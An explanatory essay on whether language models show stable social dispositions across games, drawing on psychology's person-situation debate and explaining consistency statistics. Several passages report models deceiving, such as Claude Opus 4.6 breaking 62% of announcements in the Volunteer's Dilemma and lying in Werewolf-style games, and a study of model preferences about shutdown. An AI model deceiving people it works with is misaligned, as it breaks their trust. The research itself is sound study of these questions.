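# Do language models have stable social dispositions across games and contexts?

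## What would it mean for a language model to have a stable social disposition?

A social disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way towards others, such as to cooperate with, trust, attack or deceive them. Language models differ in how they treat other players in games, and people often describe these differences as personality. The description is useful only if the behaviour persists when something changes, such as the run, the wording of the rules, the partner or the game.

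The same model can keep its word in one game and break it in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five players, all running on the same model, announce a move in each round and then choose one, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in Weakest Link, where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. It broke 62% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or the whole group loses. Anyone who had watched only one of these games would have been confident about whether the model was honest, but their conclusion would have depended on which game they saw.

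### Models, runs and agents

A language model is a neural network that continues text. In pre-training, its developer trains it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to reply as an assistant should, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful ones. Training produces a fixed set of numbers called weights.

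A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same game can therefore go differently even if nobody has changed anything. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three runs. Similarly, a model with a steady tendency to cooperate may cooperate in one run and not in another, so only repeated runs can distinguish a steady tendency from an erratic one.

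Most models also receive a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede an interaction. An agent is a model set up to act over several steps, with instructions, a memory of what has happened and sometimes tools. The harness is the software that feeds the agent observations and carries out its actions. As Anthropic points out, a test of an agent is a test of the harness and the model together. The harness may also supply text the tester has forgotten about. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that it can write the working directory and the operating system into the system prompt, so that two apparently identical tests give the model different text.

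### The games

The best-known game in this research is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 points each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
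| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 point each |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does: 5 points instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same payoffs, so if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs reward (3), punishment (1), temptation (5) and sucker (0). Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the choice, and told the models how many rounds they would play. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the option that benefits the partner or the group.

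Repeating the game changes the problem because a player can respond to what the other did last time. In early 1950, the first experimenters persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In the trust game, the first player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures reciprocity. Players who cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of others, would send nothing. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that in the original experiment, by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, 30 of 32 first players sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16.

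Other games add a round of non-binding announcements, which economists call cheap talk. An announcement can help players coordinate, or it can mislead them. A player who announces one action and takes another has broken a commitment.

### A tendency under stated conditions

To describe something's disposition is to say how it would respond under a certain condition. Philosophers usually use the example of a fragile glass, which would break if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, adds an example from human character, an irascible man, who would become angry if provoked. Calling a model "cooperative" also requires a condition, and most disputes about whether a model is cooperative are between people who have different conditions in mind.

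Lewis states this simple account in order to reject it. One problem is that testing for a disposition can change whether the thing has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it has no disposition to conduct while it is dead. Experiments on models run a similar risk. Shi and colleagues had each player write a private plan before its announcement, and they cite earlier work by Poje and colleagues (2024) in which private deliberation increased deception, so the planning stage may have caused some of the lying it was meant to record.

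A glass in a padded box does not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the padding masks the disposition. An outside influence can also make an object behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. A system prompt can have either effect. An order to win at any cost may suppress a tendency to cooperate, and an order to be generous may produce generosity in a model that otherwise shows none. In the experiment with Weakest Link and the Volunteer's Dilemma, the instructions told every player to maximise its own outcome, so the 62% describes Claude Opus 4.6 under that instruction. One solution philosophers have proposed is to include the condition in the description, for example by saying that the glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. A description of a model's disposition can likewise include the instructions the model was given.

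A single rate is also not enough to describe a disposition. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to single summary scores because they shift with the mix of situations in the test. In Affonso's results, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5% of rounds after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 93% of the time with a partner who always cooperates, under 5% with one who always defects, and 49% with one who does each half the time, even though its disposition is the same in all three cases. A rate can also group together acts of opposite character. In a bill-splitting game, Llama-4-Maverick broke nearly all its announcements, but it did so by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which saved the table money.

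A score meant to measure a tendency can also reflect ability by mistake. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that more of an ability always helps, whereas too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. A gambler, for example, can do badly by being either too reckless or too hesitant. To keep skill out of their measurements, they wrote questions so easy that no model should fail them for lack of competence. Deception games don't separate skill from tendency in this way. In Werewolf, a few players hold a secret hostile role and the rest try to expose them through conversation. According to *WOLF* (2025), earlier Werewolf tests of language models counted wins and eliminations without recording which statements were lies. A model that loses as a werewolf in such a test may be honest, or it may be lying badly. Evidence from a related game suggests that skill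 does affect the results. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites earlier work which found that stronger models deceived more effectively mainly because they argued more persuasively, and much less because they acted differently.

The way a model writes is also weak evidence of its social disposition. Affonso found that Anthropic's models wrote similar reasoning and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other companies' models. Their choices were less similar, with the small Haiku models cooperating about 40% of the time and the larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%.

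Dispositions are closely related to goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in whatever ways would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A goal would then be a flexible disposition, in which the actions change whenever the route to the outcome changes. A model might cooperate out of habit or as a means to earn points. The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma helps distinguish the two, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Gemini's pattern looks like cooperation for later reward. Claude's looks less so, although Affonso grants that Claude may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

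*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats cooperativeness (preferring joint outcomes) and competitiveness (preferring to come out ahead of others) as separate tendencies. A good team player can score high on both, so a low score on one is not evidence of the other.

### What can stay the same

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) proposes that a profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears across items, framings and tasks. A model can be consistent across some of these but not others.

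Repeat stability is the least demanding kind of stability. It means that a model behaves the same way, or does so at the same rate, when the same game is run again with nothing else changed. Wording stability means that the behaviour stays the same when the game is described differently, for instance when the players become rival firms but the payoffs don't change. Cross-game consistency means that a model behaves similarly in games with different rules, as when a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also sends money in the trust game. A tendency might also hold with one partner but not another, or hold for three rounds and fade by the tenth.

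Version drift, the change from one release of a model family to the next, should be considered separately from the stability of a single model. Affonso measured a cooperation rate of 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 1.5% for its later GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. Each release has new weights, so the old and new models could each still have a steady disposition, but a description of one release is a poor guide to the next.

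"Consistent across games" can mean two things. Level consistency means that a model cooperates at about the same rate in each game, while rank-order consistency means that models keep the same order from most to least cooperative. Suppose that three models cooperate at rates of 80%, 60% and 40% in one game and 50%, 30% and 10% in another. Every rate fell by 30 points but the order stayed the same, so the models have rank-order consistency without level consistency. Rank-order consistency is enough for choosing the most cooperative of the three, but not for knowing how often that model would cooperate in a given game.

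A conditional profile is a stable pattern such as "does X in situation A and Y in situation B", which psychologists call an if-then signature. Claude Opus 4.6's habit of cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection is a simple example. A model with a strong conditional profile may look erratic to someone who averages its behavior across situations, but still be highly predictable to someone who knows which situation it is in.

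In real data, scores usually vary with both the model and the context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts. On average, the model accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, the context for 40%, and the particular combination of the two for 20%. The context effect shifts all the models' scores together, so it doesn't change their ranking. The combination effect can change the ranking, and it did. Average agreement between the rankings was 0.66, where 1 means an identical ranking in every context. Any conditional profiles would be part of that last 20%, but so is some noise, so a pattern has to recur in fresh runs before it counts as a profile.

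### Who or what would have the disposition?

A model's weights stay fixed across prompts and partners, but they can produce dialogue for both honest and dishonest characters, so a stable disposition may belong to a character rather than to the weights. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users normally meet. On this view, honesty would be a trait of the Assistant and would tell us little about the underlying network, much as a fictional character's honesty tells us little about the author. Marks and colleagues leave open how much this view explains. The network might have goals of its own and play the Assistant as a mask, or it might be more like a simulation engine with no goals.

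Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes models that usually play the Assistant, a helpful and professional character, but sometimes slip into a different and more disturbing one. So when a model's behaviour changes during a conversation, the Assistant may have acted out of character, or another character may have replaced it.

A prompt can also assign a character outright. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five system prompts, one neutral and four assigning a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate character, and scored all 25 pairings on a measure of value alignment. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. *EigenBench* takes the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. That is a fair reading, but the split depends on the prompts, and the model would probably have accounted for more of the variation if the assigned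 characters had been milder.

Some philosophers would attribute the disposition to something other than the model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the view that the characters in these conversations are real, not illusions. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If Chalmers is right, two conversations with the same model involve two individuals, and similar behavior in both is more like a resemblance between relatives than the consistency of one individual.

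The last candidate for what has the disposition is the whole agent, including its harness, and this may be the most relevant one for someone who deploys agents. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the harness collected each player's trust ratings after every round and inserted them into that player's instructions for the next. Any lasting distrust between players therefore depended partly on the harness, and might have faded under a different one.

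### Four possible answers

Models might have broad traits, in which case a cooperative model would tend to cooperate, trust and keep its announcements in many different games, at least relative to other models. The two games that opened this discussion are some evidence against a broad trait of honesty, though two games and two models are too few to settle the question. The rates at which the models broke their announcements changed between the games, and so did which model broke more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke more of its announcements than Claude Opus 4.6 in Weakest Link (15% against none), but fewer in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it stayed below 40% in every round.

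A narrow trait would be stable within one kind of game but would not predict behavior in others. For example, a model might reliably cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, regardless of wording, but we could not infer from this how it would behave in the trust game.

If a model has a conditional profile, its behavior changes between games in a regular way. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 might keep its word in games where accurate announcements help everyone and break it in games where someone else could be left with the burden. Such a rule is easy to invent after seeing the results, so it should be tested on whether it predicts the model's behavior in a game that wasn't used to form it.

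In simple cooperation games, behaviour seems to depend on the model as well as the prompt. Under the same rules, after a partner had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. This counts against the most sceptical view, that knowing which model is playing would not improve a forecast based on the instructions, the wording and the game. A weaker sceptical view, that such gaps close or reverse as soon as the story or the assigned character changes, remains open. Affonso planned tests with cover stories and personality prompts but did not run them at scale.

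## How consistent is people's social behaviour across situations?

Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether people have broad social traits, and their evidence is the natural baseline for judging language models. Most of it consists of correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a sociability test and the number of parties people attend. A positive correlation means that people with higher scores tend to go to more parties, while a correlation near zero means that the test doesn't help predict who goes.

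If two measures are uncorrelated, someone who scores in the top half of a group on one has a 50% chance of scoring in the top half on the other. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 raises that chance to about 60%, and a correlation of 0.65 raises it to about 73%. These figures describe rank-order consistency, which is what psychologists have usually meant by consistency.

### The case against broad traits

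In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In some of the tests in their *Studies in Deceit* (1928), children marked their own work using an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied their original answers. In others, children attempted tasks that were nearly impossible with their eyes closed, so a very good score meant that they had peeked. Some children had a chance to steal coins that came with a puzzle.

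In Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty, the correlation between one kind of test and another averaged about 0.23, so a child in the more honest half on one kind had about a 57% chance of being in the more honest half on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn honest or dishonest habits for particular situations, and that honesty is not a single trait. The children were much more consistent when the situation hardly changed. Those who copied from an answer key tended to do so again on a similar test months later.

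In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared personality questionnaires with behaviour, and studies that compared behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another. In both groups, the correlations seldom exceeded 0.30. Richard Nisbett later put the upper limit at 0.40, according to W. W. Norton. Mischel concluded that nobody had demonstrated the broad consistency that trait theories required, except possibly in intelligence. The book divided the field, and some philosophers later used the same findings to argue that people lack character traits such as honesty and courage.

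*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that psychologists broadly agreed by then that average correlations between people's behaviour in different situations are low but above zero. They still disagreed about what this implied.

### Three replies

Seymour Epstein (1979) argued that researchers had relied too heavily on single acts. What someone does on one occasion depends on their mood, the people around them and chance, as well as on any trait. These other influences partly cancel out in an average, so Epstein compared averages over many days and found they were far more stable than single responses. If single tests correlate at 0.23, the standard averaging formula predicts a correlation of about 0.86 between two sets of 20 such tests, provided all the tests are equally related to one another.

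Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found a similar contrast in records of 42 people on 3,512 occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent, but people's average levels were highly stable. They also point out that anyone who averages responses tacitly admits that single ones are likely to be inconsistent. Epstein's reply therefore does not refute Mischel's point about single acts. It shows that a trait can be real and still poorly predict what someone will do on a single occasion.

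Averaging a student's punctuality over many lectures gives a better estimate of how punctual they are at lectures, but it doesn't show that they also keep a tidy room. Mischel and Philip Peake tested this at Carleton College in Minnesota, where they observed 63 students repeatedly in classrooms, dormitories, the library and other places. The students had helped to choose which behaviours counted as conscientious. Their behaviour within one kind of situation looked stable when averaged over repeated observations, but agreement between different kinds of situation stayed low. A researcher has to average over many situations as well as many occasions to get a high correlation for conscientiousness in general.

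David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) questioned whether a correlation of 0.30 or 0.40 between a trait and behaviour was small. Critics of traits often cited famous experiments in which changing the situation had a dramatic effect, such as Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks. Funder and Ozer converted the results of several such experiments into correlations and got about 0.40. If a correlation of that size is enough to show that situations matter, it is also enough for traits. The comparison doesn't make traits better at predicting a single act, but it undercuts the inference that situations must explain whatever traits don't.

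A third reply is that traits should matter most in weak situations, where people have room to differ. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, so watching drivers in that strong situation reveals little about who is cautious. Watching them on an empty road with no speed limit, a weak situation, would reveal more. A test in a strong situation may therefore miss a trait that exists.

Economic games can also be strong situations. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had people play a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. When the first player had defected, 57 of 61 people defected in return. When the first player had cooperated, 23 cooperated and 38 defected. Only the response to cooperation varied enough to show much about who was more cooperative, so Blanco and colleagues left the response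 to defection out of their correlations.

### Stable patterns and stable averages

Psychologists developed two accounts that accept both the low correlations and the stable averages. In Mischel and Shoda's account, much of what looks like inconsistency is a stable conditional profile, meaning that a person's behaviour varies with the situation in a consistent way. They compare average behaviour to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather.

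Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure, describes the children as having emotional disturbances, so they may not be typical. The researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most important conditions were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers therefore classified situations by what happened between people, whereas earlier studies had often used place or activity.

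They chose five situations: another child teased or threatened the child, another child made a friendly approach, or an adult gave praise, a warning or a time-out. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child responded. The researchers then compared each child's behaviour with the camp average for each situation. This removed the effect of situations that made everyone more aggressive and left how each child differed from the average.

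These departures were not only noise, because on average a child's pattern in one sample of encounters resembled that child's pattern in another. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. Child 9, for example, was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, in response to friendliness and not especially aggressive in response to warnings. According to Macmillan, the two were similar in overall verbal aggressiveness, so an average across situations would have hidden the difference.

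The children even distinguished between the three unpleasant situations. Across these alone, their patterns correlated at 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance, but at 0.20 for prosocial talk, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for conditional profiles is therefore much better for aggression than for friendliness, and extending it to cooperation would require separate evidence. The coefficients are averages, and individual children varied a good deal. Child 9's pattern correlated at 0.89, and Child 28's at 0.49.

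Mischel and Shoda used the Carleton data to ask why people feel more consistent than the correlations suggest. Students who described themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent between situations than students who did not. But their profiles were more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles barely repeated. The students who called themselves consistent may have been right that they had a stable pattern, though not the kind researchers had been looking for.

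William Fleeson describes a trait as including both a person's average behaviour and the variation around it. Fleeson (2001) had people report how they were behaving at that moment, several times a day for two or three weeks. They might rate how talkative or hardworking they were being on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical participant showed nearly the whole range of every trait, so an introvert was sometimes as outgoing as an extravert. But each person's average and the amount they varied were both almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to another.

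On this view, a trait is a distribution of momentary states. An extraverted person's states are highly extraverted on average, but that person can still often be quiet. The account is less specific than Mischel and Shoda's about when the person will be quiet, although Fleeson found that people differed in how strongly they responded to cues for extraverted behaviour. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since a person with a stable conditional profile who meets a similar mix of situations each week will also have a stable distribution.

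Phone records suggest that individual patterns of behaviour can be highly distinctive. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* examined 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people and found that two days from the same person were much more alike than two days from different people. A statistical model trained on how often each person opened each app over six days identified the right user 35.8% of the time, compared with about 1 time in 780 by guessing. However, phone use is very different from honesty or trust, and some of the consistency may arise because people usually have the same apps from day to day.

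### The same people in several economic games

The closest human comparison to tests of language models comes from studies in which the same people play several games. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game were more likely to cooperate in others, and they also scored higher on measures of cooperation outside the games. The correlations were about as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. The researchers called this tendency to pay a cost to help others the "cooperative phenotype". However, cooperation was unrelated to willingness to punish people who break norms.

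Blanco and colleagues found a patchier picture in a smaller group. They recruited 72 people and analysed 61 of them, leaving out those whose choices did not follow a clear pattern. Everyone played four games, once each, without learning what anyone else had done:

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split £20. The other can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing.
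- In a modified dictator game, one player chooses between keeping £20 and various equal splits, some of which cost that player a great deal.
- In the prisoner's dilemma described above, mutual cooperation pays £14 each and mutual defection £10 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets £17 and leaves the other with £7.
- In the public-good game, two players start with £10 each and decide how much to contribute. Every £1 contributed pays £0.70 to both of them.

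The 15 correlations between pairs of six decisions in these games ranged from −0.03 to 0.49. Their average, about 0.21, is close to Hartshorne and May's figure for honesty tests. The decision to return a partner's cooperation best predicted the other decisions. It correlated at 0.49 with the size of offers in the ultimatum game, 0.41 with contributions to the public good and 0.34 with choosing equal splits. The lowest offer a person would accept was almost unrelated to contributing (0.07) or to cooperating first (−0.03). Rejecting a low offer punishes the person who made it, so this agrees with the separation between cooperation and punishment that Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found.

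About a third of the players behaved consistently in the games that allowed for cooperation. Nine offered an equal split, cooperated in both positions of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their money. Eleven did none of these things. The remaining 41 cooperated in some decisions and not in others.

The study mainly tested inequality aversion, the theory that people dislike having less than others (envy) and also dislike having more (guilt). Blanco and colleagues estimated each person's envy from the offers they rejected and their guilt from the dictator game, then used these estimates to predict the other decisions. One version of the theory predicted that the 30 people with the least envy would cooperate when moving first. Of all 61 people, 21 cooperated, which was close enough to 30 for chance to explain the gap. But people with low envy were no more likely to cooperate,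 as 10 of those 30 did, compared with 11 of the other 31. A match between group averages in two games is therefore no evidence that individuals are consistent.

These correlations probably understate how consistent the players were, because each person made most of the decisions only once. But they played all four games in one session of about 50 minutes, so they could easily remember their earlier choices and may have wanted to act in line with them.

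### From games to conduct outside the laboratory

If games measure a general disposition, they should also predict how people behave elsewhere. So far, single games have predicted this only weakly. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in games and in the field. Fewer than 40% of the correlations were statistically significant. In the paper's own experiment, games poorly explained both what participants did in the field and what they said they had done in the past.

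One possible reason is that the games are too unlike the situations they are supposed to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested this with 440 people and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to a passive recipient. A few days after playing, participants came back for unrelated tasks and received €15 in cash. On their way out, they met someone collecting for charity in a university square and had no reason to think that this was part of the study. The researchers made the game more like this encounter in steps:

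| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Participants split money with another participant | 0.21 |
| A charity receives the gift | about 0.18 |
| A charity receives the gift, and participants earn the money first | about 0.58 |
| As above, and participants hand over the gift in person | 0.65 |

Almost all of the improvement came when participants had to earn the money. The final step, giving in person, added 0.07, which could easily be chance. Different groups played the later versions, so some of the differences in results may be due to who took part, though donations in the square were similar in every group. The added details did not make the games better at predicting whether participants later looked up volunteering opportunities by email, a second kind of helping. So the correlation of 0.65 is good evidence that a person behaves consistently across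 two similar situations, but weak evidence for a general trait of generosity.

The other possible reason, from Epstein, is that a single game and a single good deed are both noisy measures. Everyday good deeds are only loosely related to one another. Among the 178 Belgian students in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020), the correlations between giving blood, volunteering and giving money ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, so no game could be expected to predict all three well.

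Haesevoets and colleagues had each student play three games eight times, with different payoffs each time, and compared the results with the students' reports of their own behaviour. Combining the eight trials improved predictions of these reports most for the prisoner's dilemma, and somewhat for a game about contributing to a public good. The commons dilemma, in which players decide how much to take from a shared pool, predicted little however many trials the researchers combined. Averaging removes noise, but it doesn't help when a game doesn't measure the behaviour of interest.

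*Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) gives stronger evidence for averaging. The study had people play three games on seven occasions and recorded their helpful acts every day for two weeks. Behaviour in a single game barely predicted a single helpful act, but the games predicted helpfulness much better as the researchers averaged over more games and more acts. This is the best evidence here that the games measure a disposition that people also have outside the laboratory.

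If language models are as consistent as people, their behaviour in two different games, each played once, should therefore correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and averages over many situations should agree far more closely. A model that is generous in one game and selfish in another is doing what people often do. Experimenters can also remove most of the random noise in a model's scores by running it hundreds of times in the same game, which they cannot do with a person. If the agreement between two games is still low after that, the models must really be behaving differently in them.

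## How is consistency across games measured?

When models' scores in two games barely correlate, the models may behave differently in each game, or the scores may be too noisy to correlate with anything. Researchers therefore check how repeatable a score is within one game before they compare games. They use statistics from psychology, with models in place of people and games in place of situations.

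### Agreement within one game

Split-half reliability measures how well one batch of scores agrees with another from the same game. The researcher runs every model many times, divides each model's runs at random into two halves and calculates the model's average in each half. The correlation r between the two sets of averages understates how reliable all the runs are together, because each half contains only half of them. The standard correction is:

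reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.60, for example, the full set of runs has a reliability of 0.75.

Unreliable scores make games look less related than they are. On average, the observed correlation between two games is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both games have a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.40 will appear as 0.20.

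Some games need far more runs than others to show which of two models earns more. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play one another 300 times per pairing in each of five games, then checked how many runs it took to get the same answer as the full set. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms each decide how much to produce, 20 runs were enough for 95% of pairs. Colonel Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, needed 200. In Affonso's study, nine of the 25 models played against each fixed strategy only once per game. A play usually lasted ten rounds, but the rounds aren't independent runs, since a model's choice in one round depends on what happened in the last.

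### Agreement between games

The correlation between two games, calculated over models, measures rank-order consistency. Let a be how far a model's cooperation rate is above or below the average in one game, and b the same for another game. Then, adding up over all the models:

r = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The numerator is positive when models that are above average in one game tend to be above average in the other. Dividing by the denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. With more than two games, researchers usually average the correlations for all the pairs (703 pairs for 38 games).

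Because a and b are differences from each game's own average, this correlation is unaffected if every model cooperates less in one of the games. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is affected. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between models:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

In the earlier example, three models' cooperation rates were spaced 20 points apart and all fell by 30 points from one game to another. The correlation between the two games is 1, but the ICC is only 0.28. Subtracting each game's average first raises the ICC to 1. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, make this kind of adjustment before using reliability, correlation and the ICC to filter the habits of working agents. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers state whether they adjusted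 for each game's average.

### Splitting the variance

A low ICC has two possible causes. Every model may have changed in the same way between games, or each may have changed in its own way. To tell these apart, researchers treat a score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + game effect + model-by-game effect + noise

The model effect is how much more a model cooperates than the others, averaged over games. The game effect is how much more cooperation a game produces, averaged over models. The model-by-game effect, or interaction, is whatever is particular to one model in one game. If the design is balanced, so that every model plays every game equally often, the variances add up too:

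V(total) = V(model) + V(game) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

In Table 1, three invented models play three games, and the figures are cooperation rates in per cent.

**Table 1**

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Model C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Model A's average is 30 points above the overall average of 40, and Game 1's average is 10 points above it. Adding these gives 40 + 30 + 10 = 80, which is Model A's score in Game 1. The same sum works for the other eight scores, so there is no interaction between model and game. Squaring each model's difference from the overall average and adding the squares over the nine cells gives 5,400. The same calculation for games gives 600, so models account for 90% of the total variation and games for 10%. The models rank in the same order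 in every game, though their scores differ between games.

**Table 2**

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model C | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In Table 2, every model and every game averages 50, so the same sum predicts 50 everywhere. That is 30 points too low for Model A in Game 1 and 30 points too high in Game 2, with the reverse for Model C, so all of the variance comes from the interaction between model and game. The correlation between Games 1 and 2 is −1, and correlations with Game 3 are undefined because all the models score the same there. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the models were interchangeable, which would be a serious mistake when choosing a partner for Game 1, where Model A scores 80 and Model C scores 20.

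An interaction like this is a conditional profile only if it repeats. If each figure in Table 2 came from a single run, the 80s and 20s could be due to chance. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes the same limit in its own design, which had one observation per combination and so could not separate the highest-order interaction from error. Researchers can test whether an interaction repeats by running every model in every game several times, calculating the interaction separately in two halves of the runs, and checking whether the halves agree. Mischel and Shoda tested their campers' patterns in much the same way.

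Estimates from a few models can also show a large interaction by chance. Hung (2026) checked for this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memories, in five question formats. Five models gave enough usable answers to analyze. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4% would remain if the format changed. Hung then ran the same analysis on artificial data in which the format had no effect. The estimated share that depended on the combination was below 36.5% in 95% of cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 87.6%.

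### Averaging over games

Averaging over games helps because the model effect is the same in each game, while the interactions and the noise partly cancel out. If the average correlation between two games is r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k games:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The split-half correction is this formula with k = 2. A high reliability means that an average over a different set of similar games would put the models in nearly the same order. It does not mean that the average predicts any one game well. The correlation between the average and one further game is √(r × reliability), which can never exceed √r. With r = 0.20, near the bottom of the range for people:

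| Games averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one further game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 38 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

An overall cooperation score based on 38 games would therefore be excellent by the usual standards. But a model that scored in the more cooperative half would have only about a 64% chance of being in the more cooperative half in the next game. The better way to compare models in one particular game is to test them in that game.

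More runs are a poor substitute for more games. With k games and n runs of each:

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/k + V(noise)/(kn))

Suppose that 20% of the variance, excluding the game effect, comes from the model, 60% from the interaction between model and game, and 20% from noise. A single run of one game then has a reliability of 0.20. Repeating that game endlessly would raise it only to 0.25, because repetition averages out the noise but not the interaction. Running ten games once each would raise it to 0.71. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) found something similar in tests of students, where reliability depended mainly on how many tasks each student completed and less on how many people marked each task. In Hung's study, the five formats together had a reliability of 0.348, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

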